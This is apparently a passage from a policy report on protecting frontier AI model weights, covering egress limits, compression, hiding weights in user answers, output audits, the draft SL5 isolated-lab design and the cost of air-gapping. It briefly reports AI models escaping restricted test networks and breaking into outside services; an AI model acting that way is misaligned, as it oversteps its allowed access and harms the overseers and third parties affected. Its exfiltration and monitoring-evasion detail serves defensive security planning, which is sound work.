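That figure comes from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, whose score on a general knowledge test fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 percent. To recover, the model needed further training on a billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of the original training data. A model with 7 billion parameters did worse at about tenfold compression, with its score falling from 70.5 to 48.5 percent, although it got only a twentieth as much retraining. Brown and colleagues found signs that a 70-billion-parameter model could shrink 160-fold, but they measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not how well the model worked.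 A cautious defender can therefore reasonably plan for sixteenfold compression, but 160-fold is still speculative.

The defender can also compress the model's answers, by a broadly similar factor. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses a second, small language model to predict each token, so that predictable tokens need very few bits. A computer outside the enclave runs the same small model to restore the text before sending it to the customer.

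Applying their results to the public service, and assuming that their ratios refer to plain text at four bytes a token, gives these figures:

| How the answers leave the enclave | Megabits per second | Time for 2 TB | Time after sixteenfold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 320 | 14 hours | 52 minutes |
| Token numbers, at 17 bits each | 170 | 26 hours | 1.6 hours |
| Compressed without loss, to 7.3 percent | 23 | 8 days | 12 hours |
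| Rewritten briefly, then compressed, to 3.9 percent | 12 | 15 days | 22 hours |

The effects of compressing the answers and compressing the weights roughly cancel out, so stealing the weights from a large public service would still take hours, about as long as before. The lab would also have to run an extra model on every token at both ends, and customers might not want shortened answers.

Rinberg and colleagues also tested a more extreme method, in which a small model outside asked a large model ten yes-or-no questions about the small model's attempt at a problem, so only ten bits had to leave. This closed 23 to 72 percent of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. However, much of the gain came from the small model rechecking its own work. On a set of school mathematics problems, it corrected 23 percent of its mistakes when the large model answered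 its questions and 19 percent when it answered them itself. The method is interesting for a lab with a very tight limit on outgoing data, but it isn't yet a replacement for sending the large model's answers.

### Patient attackers

An egress limit slows theft but does not cap the total amount stolen, so its value depends on monitoring that catches the thief before the transfer finishes. If the defender has a 1 percent chance of noticing each day, a thief who needs 185 days succeeds about 16 percent of the time. Compressing the data sixteenfold shortens the theft to about 12 days and raises the chance of success to 89 percent.

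The lab can make monitoring easier by comparing the amount of data that left with the size of the answers users received. If data leaves at 1 megabit per second and the answers account for only 0.32, other data is leaving too. A careful thief would therefore hide the weights inside the answers.

Brown and colleagues estimated how long this would take on a public service, for a thief who has already broken into the servers and collects the data through fake customer accounts:

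days = compressed size of the weights ÷ (data sent to each account per day × number of accounts × share of the data that can be hidden)

They took a model of 3.6 terabytes, compressed 32-fold, and 200,000 fake accounts. If a tenth of the data in each answer can carry hidden bits, the times are:

- 188 days if each account receives ten pages of text a day
- 3.7 days if it also receives one picture
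- 4.5 hours if it receives half an hour of speech as well

Theft through text alone is fairly slow, even from a service with 100 million daily users, because the thief can use only a small part of the traffic. The 14 hours calculated above is the worst case, in which the thief controls the whole connection. Pictures and speech make theft much faster, so Brown and colleagues suggest producing them on separate servers and letting the machines that hold the main model send out only text. The 188-day theft succeeds 83 percent of the time at their assumed detection rate of 0.1 percent a day, and 15 percent of the time at 1 percent a day.

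Another defence is to check that the answers sent to users are the ones the model produced. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a separate server that audits a random sample of them. If the attacker could predict which answers the server would pick, they could hide data in the others. The server could also leak weights, but it only has to send out its verdicts, so its egress limit can be extremely low. Even light sampling should catch a long theft. If each of the 200,000 accounts received one altered answer a day for 188 days, an audit of one answer in 10,000 would examine about 3,800 of the altered answers. Small numerical differences between chips make an exact comparison difficult, which may leave some room for hidden data.

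By October 2026, Anthropic was running a prototype of this kind of check on its production systems. It also added digital signatures to all its internal token traffic, and these had so far caught one rare and harmless error.

Changing the weights themselves seems less promising. Brown and colleagues trained a model to be harder to compress, but this lengthened the theft by only 3 to 10 percent, or about a day on a 12-day theft. They also tested a scheme that regularly rearranges the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. An attacker could easily undo this for a single layer, but recovering a whole model looked much harder.

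A hidden mark in the weights worked better, but only for tracing a theft afterwards. It records where and when a copy was made and takes a tenth of a second to add. The mark survived further training, but Brown and colleagues did not test whether a thief could remove it on purpose.

### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor may not need a model's weights if it can train an imitation on the model's answers, a technique called distillation. Guo and Tomlinson list distillation among the main threats to AI data centres and note that Anthropic has reported such attacks on its own models.

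An egress limit offers almost no protection here. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each come to 4 gigabytes, which would pass through a cap of 1 megabit per second in about nine hours. Every byte is legitimate output, so an audit of the answers would find nothing wrong. Guo and Tomlinson recommend recording questions and answers so the company can spot suspicious patterns. The company can also limit how much each customer may ask, though an attacker can spread the questions over many accounts.

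Brown and colleagues note that distilled models, which are trained to imitate another model, typically perform significantly below the original, so a state that wants the full capability still has reason to try to steal the weights. Distillation is mainly a problem for models on public sale. A lab that keeps its best model for internal use avoids most of this risk, because an outsider first has to get an account inside the network.

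## What would a fully isolated frontier AI lab look like?

A lab that keeps its best model for its own staff could go beyond an egress limit and cut its whole research network off from the internet. The draft SL5 standard is the most detailed public design for such a lab. Researchers would work in shielded rooms on a closed network, and the model weights would stay in separate enclaves, each in a single building. No company has announced building such a lab. US agencies run finished AI models on classified networks, but no one is publicly known to have trained a frontier model under such conditions.

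### Who wrote the design

Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 in March 2026. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, which began a year earlier as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit. The task force's technical group has about 100 members, including security engineers from frontier labs. The acknowledgements list OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the NSA. They include a disclaimer that being listed does not imply endorsement, so the names are not evidence that either company plans to build such a lab.

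The draft contains 43 controls, written as additions to NIST SP 800-53, a widely used US catalogue of security measures. It covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chip features, and leaves most ordinary security to existing rules. The aim is to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, so that a lab could put it in place within six months of deciding to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, puts this period at three to six months. A lab could therefore construct the buildings early and keep working much as it does now until the threat seemed to justify the change.

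### A researcher's day

Suppose a researcher works in San Francisco on a model that runs in a data centre in Texas. Her office is in a "Red Zone", an area built to whichever part of ICD 705 applies. Other rooms in the same building can be a "Black Zone", which has no network path to anything protected and where she could read the web.

She leaves her phone outside and enters through a vestibule, a small space between two interlocking doors. Sensors there check that nobody has followed her. The Red Zone has no wireless devices, cameras or microphones, and no windows unless safety rules require them. She can't hold a video call with a colleague in Texas, so they would presumably have to write to each other or travel.

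She can write and test code fairly freely on the main isolated network. AI models can also design experiments and run them there, on confined machines with few privileges. She can question the protected model and read its answers, but she has no direct access to its weights.

A researcher studying how the model works internally has to run her code inside a weight enclave, where the draft bans interactive coding. She writes the program outside, and someone tests and signs it before it runs. If each round took half an hour, she would get 16 rounds in an eight-hour day, while in an ordinary lab she might change a line and look at the result hundreds of times. The half hour is a guess, and a lab could shorten the rounds by automating much of the testing. Two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights, and at least one must be a "custodian" from the highest of the draft's five staff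 levels.

The rule about who may be in the room looks hardest to follow. Only people at that highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Every computer on the isolated network is in a Red Zone, so each researcher needs either the top clearance or an escort all day. If one custodian could escort five researchers, a lab with 1,000 researchers would need 200 custodians. Clearing everyone to the top level would remove the need for escorts, but that level is meant for the few people who look after the weights. A later version will probably need a separate rule for ordinary research offices.

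### The link between sites

Traffic between San Francisco and Texas passes through two encryption devices from different makers at each end. Each device must meet at least level 3 of 4 in a US government standard for encryption hardware. The NSA certifies devices to stricter standards, but a lab would need government cooperation to get them.

A safe encryption device stops all traffic when it fails, because otherwise it would send data unencrypted. If each device works 99.9 percent of the time, a link with four devices in a row would be down for about 35 hours a year, compared with 18 hours for a link with one device at each end. Spare pairs would reduce the downtime, but Thiergart and colleagues list how to arrange them as an open question.

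The draft also requires hardened, alarmed conduit for traffic that leaves a Red Zone from a weight enclave, even if encrypted. US rules for SCIFs require this only for unencrypted traffic. The draft's overview mentions conduit for nearby connections, which is practical on one campus. But the detailed rule has no exception for distance, so it would also apply to a link between California and Texas, where a lab is unlikely to lay alarmed conduit.

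### A training run

A training run under the draft would go roughly like this:

1. Staff screen the training data in a staging area and bring in what passes.
2. Engineers test and sign the training code.
3. The accelerators in the enclave check each other's identity and refuse to run unsigned code. They encrypt everything they send to one another.
4. The run takes place in that one enclave, and its checkpoints stay there.
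5. Researchers on the main network follow its progress through the enclave's capped outgoing link.
6. If another site needs the finished model, staff carry it there on encrypted disks.

The last step is fairly easy, since the weights fit on a few drives. Repairs are harder. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failed machine can halt a run of several weeks. Each technician would need the top clearance or an escort, so the lab would have to keep custodians on duty day and night.

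A bigger constraint is that one site may not have enough electricity and cooling for the largest runs. Companies therefore train in several data centres at once. Microsoft, for example, connects sites with dedicated optical fibre so they can work together almost in real time. However, the draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves.

The draft suggests daily exchanges by disk for reinforcement learning, but only as a speculative workaround. A 60-day run would then have 60 exchanges, whereas an ordinary run of the same length would have about 518,000 if its chips exchanged results every ten seconds. It is unclear whether a frontier model would learn well with so few exchanges.

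A lab could avoid the problem by building one very large site, but it would have to make that decision years before isolating anything. A single site also makes sabotage or an armed attack more damaging.

### What the draft leaves open

The design includes the remote office largely because of staff preferences. Thiergart said in the talk *Security* (2025) that engineers at frontier labs do not want to move to the desert to be near a data centre. The draft leaves open whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a leading state. If nobody can, training across several sites would depend on couriers, and the San Francisco office would also be hard to justify.

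Private vetting is another open question. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart argued that US clearances are too slow for the AI industry and that labs rely on many technical staff who are not US citizens. The draft proposes a private version of the government's disclosure form, with new checks every 13 months for custodians and every 18 months for the lowest level. It does not settle how to screen foreign staff to an equivalent standard, or how much monitoring is feasible under the stricter laws of Illinois and California, where several of the labs are based.

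Government help might solve part of this. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the federal government should treat the labs' security as its own responsibility because the national interest is at stake. That could give labs access to better vetting, but it would also give the government more influence over whom they hire.

A company's own security chief also has a conflict of interest when accrediting its buildings. Refusing a finished data centre could idle billions of dollars of the company's chips, whereas an intelligence agency official loses little by refusing a contractor's room. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether self-certification gives any meaningful assurance. RAND has described alternatives, including a government regime for high-risk developers and an industry consortium that certifies its members. Either would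 put the decision outside the company, but a consortium funded by the labs might be reluctant to fail one of them.

The draft also does not settle how much shielding the racks need, or whether a weight enclave needs its own building or only a separate room or rack. The answers to these construction questions could change the cost considerably.

### Running a model and training one

Isolated AI systems already exist for government use. Amazon and Microsoft operate separate cloud regions for Secret and Top Secret work. In 2024 Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies, where the model could read files but did not learn from them. In 2025 Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models for customers in classified environments.

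*CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reports a plan, announced in July 2026, to add classified computing capacity by running CoreWeave's AI cloud inside SCIF-accredited data centres. CoreWeave rents chips to the largest AI labs, and the defence contractor Leidos will handle accreditation and secure architecture. The customers are US intelligence and defence agencies, so the project has the government sponsor that a private lab normally lacks.

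These systems are weak evidence that a frontier lab could work in isolation, because running a finished model is much easier than training a new one:

| | Running a finished model | Training a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| What has to come in | The weights, once per version, and software updates | Trillions of tokens of data and a steady supply of new code |
| How often the code changes | Seldom | Daily |
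| Who needs access | A small operations team, plus users who see only answers | Many researchers and engineers |
| Chips | From a few servers upwards | Tens of thousands or more, working together |
| Public examples | Several, on classified networks | None |

Storing a model's weights on a classified network doesn't protect copies kept elsewhere. If the company that developed the model keeps the same weights on a connected network, a thief can target that copy instead. The draft SL5 standard is meant to protect the weights at every stage, from training to use inside the lab.

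Thiergart asked in 2025 whether a lab at this level could keep running models or would have to close everything. The draft allows the lab to run them only for its own staff and agents, because the public must not be able to reach anything on the isolated network. A company that wanted to sell the same model would have to put a copy somewhere less secure.

### Less demanding standards

Most companies would have to reach lower security levels before level 5. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied their practices, told the newspaper that neither had fully reached level 3. In May 2025, Thiergart informally guessed that most frontier labs were just finishing level 2. None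 of this is a published audit, but it suggests that labs are still far from level 5.

RAND has worked on a standard for level 3, and one of its researchers presented it at a NIST (2026) workshop in July 2026. Thiergart presented the SL5 design there, and Luis Cosio, another of the draft's authors, presented "AI705", an adaptation of ICD 705 to AI data centres.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that none of the widely used security standards was designed for a data centre that trains frontier models for a single owner. The standards concentrate on traffic entering and leaving a network, but most traffic in a training cluster passes between machines inside it, often too fast to inspect. An air gap would not make this internal traffic easier to inspect, or reduce the expensive computing time lost when a lab stops a run to investigate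 an intruder.

The think tank recommends starting from existing standards and adding rules for AI, which is how Thiergart and colleagues built their draft. It also recommends the strongest protection for the controllers used to manage servers remotely, because an attacker who takes over that management system can reach the whole cluster. The SL5 draft has detailed rules for accelerator firmware but leaves start-up checks on other components to existing frameworks, so a lab that followed only the draft's 43 controls would miss those checks.

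Guo and Tomlinson cover those controllers, but their NIST draft is limited to the computing environment. A separate effort will deal with buildings, power and cooling, suppliers and staff. Guo and Tomlinson say operators sometimes need physical air gaps to keep training data clean and comply with the law, but they do not require them. The public comment period ended in September 2026. According to the draft, AI data centres still have no established security standards.

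### Objections to the design

Many doubt that a company would accept such rules. The blog AI Lab Watch argues that strong security is costly and that companies are likely to abandon their current plans, as all their safety policies allow. Thiergart's own 2025 talk supports part of this objection. He said that the extreme compartmentalisation of secret US programmes sacrifices too much productivity. To reduce this loss, the 2026 draft lets researchers experiment freely outside the enclaves. A lab under commercial pressure could still adopt only the less burdensome rules and call the result SL5, particularly if it certifies itself.

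Following government practice does not guarantee security either. IAPS points out that foreign actors frequently breach even high-security government systems. This is a good reason to doubt how well a SCIF-grade lab would be protected, but a weaker argument against air gaps, because the best-known recent breaches of US agencies were on connected networks.

The design also protects weights better than ideas. Its strictest barriers surround the enclaves, while research notes and experimental code are on the main isolated network, where many more people work. A spy could therefore steal a ten-page description of a training method without entering an enclave. RAND considers such insights far harder to contain than weights.

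The AI models may be the least tested part of such a lab. They would run experiments on the main network with code that has not passed full human review, and OpenAI's models got out of a restricted network in July 2026. The air gap should stop a similar escape from reaching the internet, but it would not protect other machines inside the gap. Thiergart and colleagues leave defences specifically against misaligned models to later versions. In 2025 Thiergart said that no design could contain a superintelligent system indefinitely, and that strong containment could only provide time to find something better.

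## When is isolation worth its cost for frontier training and weight storage?

Isolation is worthwhile when the losses it is expected to prevent outweigh the construction cost and the slower research. The slowdown is much the larger of the two burdens, so the decision depends mostly on how much isolation would delay the work. Isolation is easily justified for spare copies of weights, because storing them offline slows down almost no one, but it is not justified for a model on public sale. Training runs and models used only inside a lab fall between these cases, and whether to isolate them depends on how likely a state is to attempt theft.

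### A break-even test

For any one year, a lab should isolate if:

fall in the chance of theft × loss from a theft > building cost + slowdown × value of research

Suppose, for illustration, that a SCIF-grade site costs $1 billion more than an ordinary one and lasts ten years. The lab does $20 billion of research a year, isolation slows it by 10 percent, and a theft would cost $50 billion. Isolation then costs $2.1 billion a year, $0.1 billion for the site and $2 billion for the slower research. That is 4.2 percent of the cost of a theft, so to break even, isolation must cut the yearly chance of theft by 4.2 percentage points, for example from 10 percent to 5.8 percent. If isolation slows research by 30 percent, it must cut the chance by 12.2 points.

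The last three columns show the required cut, in percentage points, for thefts of different cost:

| Slowdown | Yearly cost | Theft costs $10 billion | $50 billion | $250 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.1 billion | 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 1% | $0.3 billion | 3 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| 10% | $2.1 billion | 21 | 4.2 | 0.84 |
| 30% | $6.1 billion | 61 | 12.2 | 2.4 |
| 50% | $10.1 billion | Impossible | 20.2 | 4.0 |

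Tripling the building cost would raise the 4.2 points only to 4.6, but tripling the slowdown would nearly triple them. A 0.5 percent slowdown costs as much as the building. No lab has published a measurement of the slowdown, so a lab would learn more from a trial of isolated work than from another construction quote.

The test also rules out isolation where the risk is already low, because a lab with a 3 percent yearly chance of theft can't reduce it by 4.2 percentage points.

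The loss from a theft is hard to estimate. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* puts US spending on the intellectual property behind the F-35 fighter at more than $50 billion, and China stole many of the designs. But the United States kept its own copy, so the loss could be much smaller than the cost of the designs, or larger if the stolen copies changed the outcome of a war. The cost of the research slowdown from isolation is also hard to estimate. Valuing it at 10 percent of a lab's research budget is too low if the research earns much more than it costs.

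### Losses that fall on the public

A company will normally count only its own losses. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor in an AI system to exploit in a war, which wouldn't affect the company's peacetime profits. IAPS expects private firms to spend too little on security because their accounts don't include harm to national security or to other companies.

Suppose only $10 billion of the $50 billion loss falls on the company. At a 10 percent slowdown, isolation is worthwhile for society if it cuts the risk by 4.2 percentage points, but the company needs a cut of 21 points. If the actual cut is 10 points, the company would pay $2.1 billion a year to reduce its expected losses by $1 billion, and the public's expected losses would fall by another $4 billion. A subsidy of just over $1.1 billion would change the company's decision and still leave the public about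 $2.9 billion better off.

A small chance of disaster can outweigh everything else. If a stolen model had a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, the expected loss would rise by $100 billion and the required cut would fall to 1.4 percentage points. Such guesses can justify almost any expense, so it matters whether the theft makes the disaster more likely. The theft may add little risk if anyone can download a similar model a few months later.

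The slowdown affects the public too. People may get new medicines later, but they also get more time to prepare for dangerous uses of AI. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast would count part of the slowdown as a benefit.

### Five assets

The test gives very different answers for different assets. All the figures here are illustrative:

| Asset | Yearly cost of isolation | Loss from theft | Required cut in yearly risk | Result |
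|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare copies of weights | $1 million for a vault | $50 billion | 0.002 points | Isolate now |
| Training run | $0.1 billion and a 10% slowdown | $50 billion | 4.2 points | Isolate if a state is likely to attack |
| Model used only inside the lab | $0.1 billion and a 5% slowdown | $50 billion | 2.2 points | Isolate earlier than training |
| Model served to the public | $0.1 billion and $10 billion of lost profit | $10 billion | Over 100 points | Isolate only in part |
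| Algorithmic ideas | $0.1 billion and a 30% slowdown | $50 billion | 12.2 points | Isolate a few |

These costs overlap. A lab that has already isolated its training network can run internal models there for little extra.

If the spare copies account for a tenth of a 10 percent yearly risk, moving them offline cuts the risk by one percentage point, which is 500 times the reduction the test requires.

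The lab can reduce the slowdown by isolating only its largest training runs and leaving small experiments on a connected network. If a quarter of its research goes through the isolated site and slows by 10 percent, the cost falls to $0.6 billion and the required cut to 1.2 points. But anyone who broke into the connected network would then learn some of the lab's methods from the small experiments.

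A finished model is easier to isolate than a training run, and if only the lab uses the model, isolating it doesn't cut off any customers. Nevo proposes that the US government start with small secure sites that can run models but not train them from scratch. Such a site could also receive a model whose importance became clear only after training.

Labs also have a reason to isolate internal models during testing, which is to stop them from attacking outside systems. In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of a restricted test network and broke into four outside services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to security experts cited in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026), ordinary network restrictions may no longer be enough for testing the models most capable of hacking. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks,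 2026) reports escapes from internal testing at Anthropic as well. A lab could air-gap only these tests, so the slowdown to its research should be small, though some tests need a realistic copy of the internet.

Air-gapping a public model would end the service. The loss from theft is also smaller than for a private one, because competitors can already learn from the public model's answers. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that six China-based firms had used large-scale distillation to copy capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Limiting egress and monitoring customers closely is better value for such a model.

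Ideas are the hardest asset to judge. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider it extremely difficult, and possibly infeasible, to isolate ideas completely, and the highest level of protection they describe includes living quarters on site. The 30 percent slowdown may therefore be an underestimate. But a good idea can be more valuable than any single model. A rival that stole the method of training models from human feedback before it was published would have gained no usable model, but could have improved every model it trained afterward. Other ideas give an advantage for only a few weeks, so it makes sense to isolate only the few that are likely to stay secret and useful for years.

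### Readiness or partial measures?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the experts in the RAND study of algorithmic ideas mostly agreed on the facts but disagreed about whether the benefit of strong security justified its cost. Those who wanted strong security didn't generally deny that it was expensive, nor did those who stressed the expense generally deny the need for it.

Nevo and the SL5 Task Force want readiness to isolate in place now, which is a smaller demand than immediate isolation. Nevo argues that this readiness does not by itself slow AI progress, so the break-even test should count the cost of building it but not a slowdown.

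Suppose a prepared lab can isolate within six months of deciding to, while an unprepared one needs three years. Once the threat is serious, isolation lowers the annual chance of a $50 billion loss by 10 percentage points, which prevents $5 billion of expected loss a year. It also costs $2 billion a year in lost speed, so the net gain is $3 billion a year. The prepared lab gets this gain for an extra two and a half years, for a total of $7.5 billion. If preparation costs $1 billion, it is worthwhile if the lab has at least a 13 percent chance of needing isolation. But the $1 billion covers only the building, and if new chips, software and tests raised the cost to $5 billion, the chance would have to be at least 67 percent.

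In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) argues for less demanding measures. He led the revision of Anthropic's safety policy but gives his own views here. He sees no plausible way to protect weights from state-backed attacks within two years without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. He writes that if weights became a top target for the best-resourced states, the necessary measures would seem "incompatible in any near term with being a high-velocity AI development company".

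Karnofsky wants the greatest reduction in risk for the least harm to the business. He considers Anthropic's egress limits a fairly good bet, but worries that focusing on weights took effort away from dull, general improvements that protect against many kinds of attack.

His argument is persuasive against full isolation by one company in the near future. It is weaker against preparing to isolate, which doesn't change daily work until the company decides to go ahead. Partial measures also leave in place much of the risk from top-priority state operations, so a lab that relies on them is betting that it won't become a target of one before it can do more.

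Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) takes a similar position. It recommends security roughly at RAND's level 4 for the whole industry once AI can automate research, but it does not commit Anthropic to reaching that level alone, promising instead ambitious research projects on defending against the best-resourced attackers. The policy also says that developers bound by the same credible safety rules don't need to treat each other as threats to their weights, so an effective agreement among rivals could reduce how much isolation each needs.

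### Does theft matter if rivals catch up within months?

Since January 2026, the best openly available models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. A British government institute found a gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

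In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that stolen weights would sell for much. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that US firms can stay competitive even if rivals distil their models, provided the US models are more efficient, cheaper or better suited to particular tasks.

If the $50 billion loss assumed that a thief would have a year's use of the model before a free equivalent appeared, a four-month gap reduces it to about $17 billion. The required cut in risk then rises from 4.2 to 12.6 percentage points, which is a serious objection to isolating any model that is about to go on sale. The shorter gap also favours egress limits, because if a limit makes the theft take six months, the weights will on average be out of date before the thief has them all, unless compression shortens the transfer.

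The objection is weaker for a lab's best internal model. Epoch AI compares released models, so an unreleased model may be more than four months ahead of open ones. Even a short lead can be useful. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that if the leading closed models were safe and open ones dangerous, a six-month gap would give people time for warnings and preparation. The gap may also be short partly because companies have copied from the leaders, in which case it is a poor guide to how fast rivals would advance if labs were better protected.

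Open models also don't reduce the damage from sabotage. Thiergart expects the incentive to sabotage a rival's models to grow steeply if the United States and China are level when AI begins to do most AI research, because a side that loses a few weeks might never catch up. She says other states that are good at hacking would still have reasons to attack US labs even if China no longer needed to.

Labs have good reason to protect weights from smaller states and criminals even if their ideas leak. Banerjee suspects that an attacker able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the lab's algorithmic secrets too, but those secrets are useful only with enough chips and engineers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of one model, while analysts put its total hardware spending at well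 over $500 million. A thief with a model's weights can skip most of that investment. This reason is weaker against China, which already has the engineers and many chips.

### Would a careful lab fall behind?

Anthropic warns in its policy that if one developer pauses to add protections while others continue, the least careful companies will set the pace. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage considers a security measure that slows a company by, say, 50 percent when its lead over rivals is narrow.

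Suppose a lab has a four-month lead and would otherwise advance as fast as its rivals. If isolation slows its work by 10 percent, the lab loses 1.2 months of that lead each year and all of it in 40 months. With a 50 percent slowdown, the lead would be gone in eight months. A theft could wipe out the lead at once, but cutting the yearly chance of theft by 10 percentage points saves only 0.4 months of lead a year on average. Even with the 10 percent slowdown, isolation would have to cut that chance by more than 30 points to save more of the lead than the lab loses by working more slowly.

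This test is much harder to pass than the one in dollars, which explains why a company might refuse to isolate alone even if it took theft seriously. The result depends heavily on the slowdown. If the slowdown were 3 percent, a cut of 9 points would be enough. The slowdown might also shrink as AI does more of the research, since agents inside the network don't need phones or clearances, though testing and signing their code would still take time.

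If every US lab had to isolate its most capable models, none would lose ground to another by doing so. They could still lose ground to foreign labs, so a national rule would work best for protections that cause little slowdown. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, accept that a company acting alone may fall behind, and conclude that Anthropic should therefore campaign harder for regulation. The first lab to isolate might also influence the rest. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective protections if the cost is comparable.

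The essay *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* raises the opposite worry, that states may race harder if nobody can steal the winner's model, because winning becomes more valuable and losing worse. The essay presents this as plausible but does not conclude that better security would do more harm than good. Labs already compete intensely with fairly weak security, so the fear of theft does not seem to hold them back much.

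### What to build early, and who should pay

According to IAPS, building security features into a data centre is simpler and cheaper than adding them later, so a lab has to decide on the location, shielding, conduits and chip features years ahead. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise organisations that may need the top security levels to start planning vetting programmes and supplier checks now, too.

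A lab that waits for clear evidence of need before starting to build will probably be late. Level 5 could take five years of research and development, according to the summary of *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. In February 2026, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of AI reaching the capabilities in question within two years. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that without a special effort, level 5 will probably arrive only after AI can automate AI research.

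A lab can delay the rules that cause most of the slowdown. If its buildings and systems are ready, it can ban phones, search people at exits, require signed code and cut its outside links within months. In the meantime, it could have one research team work under these rules for a few weeks to measure the slowdown, and decide in advance what would trigger isolation. If isolation cuts the yearly risk of theft by 10 percentage points, it is worthwhile if a theft would cost more than $21 billion at a 10 percent slowdown, or $61 billion at 30 percent.

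Better records of attacks would make such a trigger more reliable. According to IAPS, most AI companies don't have to report security incidents, and OpenAI did not tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged the attacker had acted alone. If labs reported breaches and near misses to the government, it would help everyone estimate the chance of theft.

Companies should pay for measures that mainly protect their own business, such as vaults for spare copies and egress limits. The case for public money is stronger when a measure mostly benefits others. Nevo wants the government to own the full-scale secure data centres, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, and run them with companies as it runs the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Thiergart suggests rewarding secure labs with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations. IAPS wants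 governments to fund research that many companies could use to protect chips, supply chains and weights.

Public money for buildings could help labs prepare to isolate, but it would do little to persuade them to do it. If isolation slows research by 10 percent, the building is only about 5 percent of the yearly cost. A government that pays for a site should agree with the lab in advance on who decides when to cut the network links, because a company that stands to lose $2 billion a year from slower research has good reason to postpone the decision.
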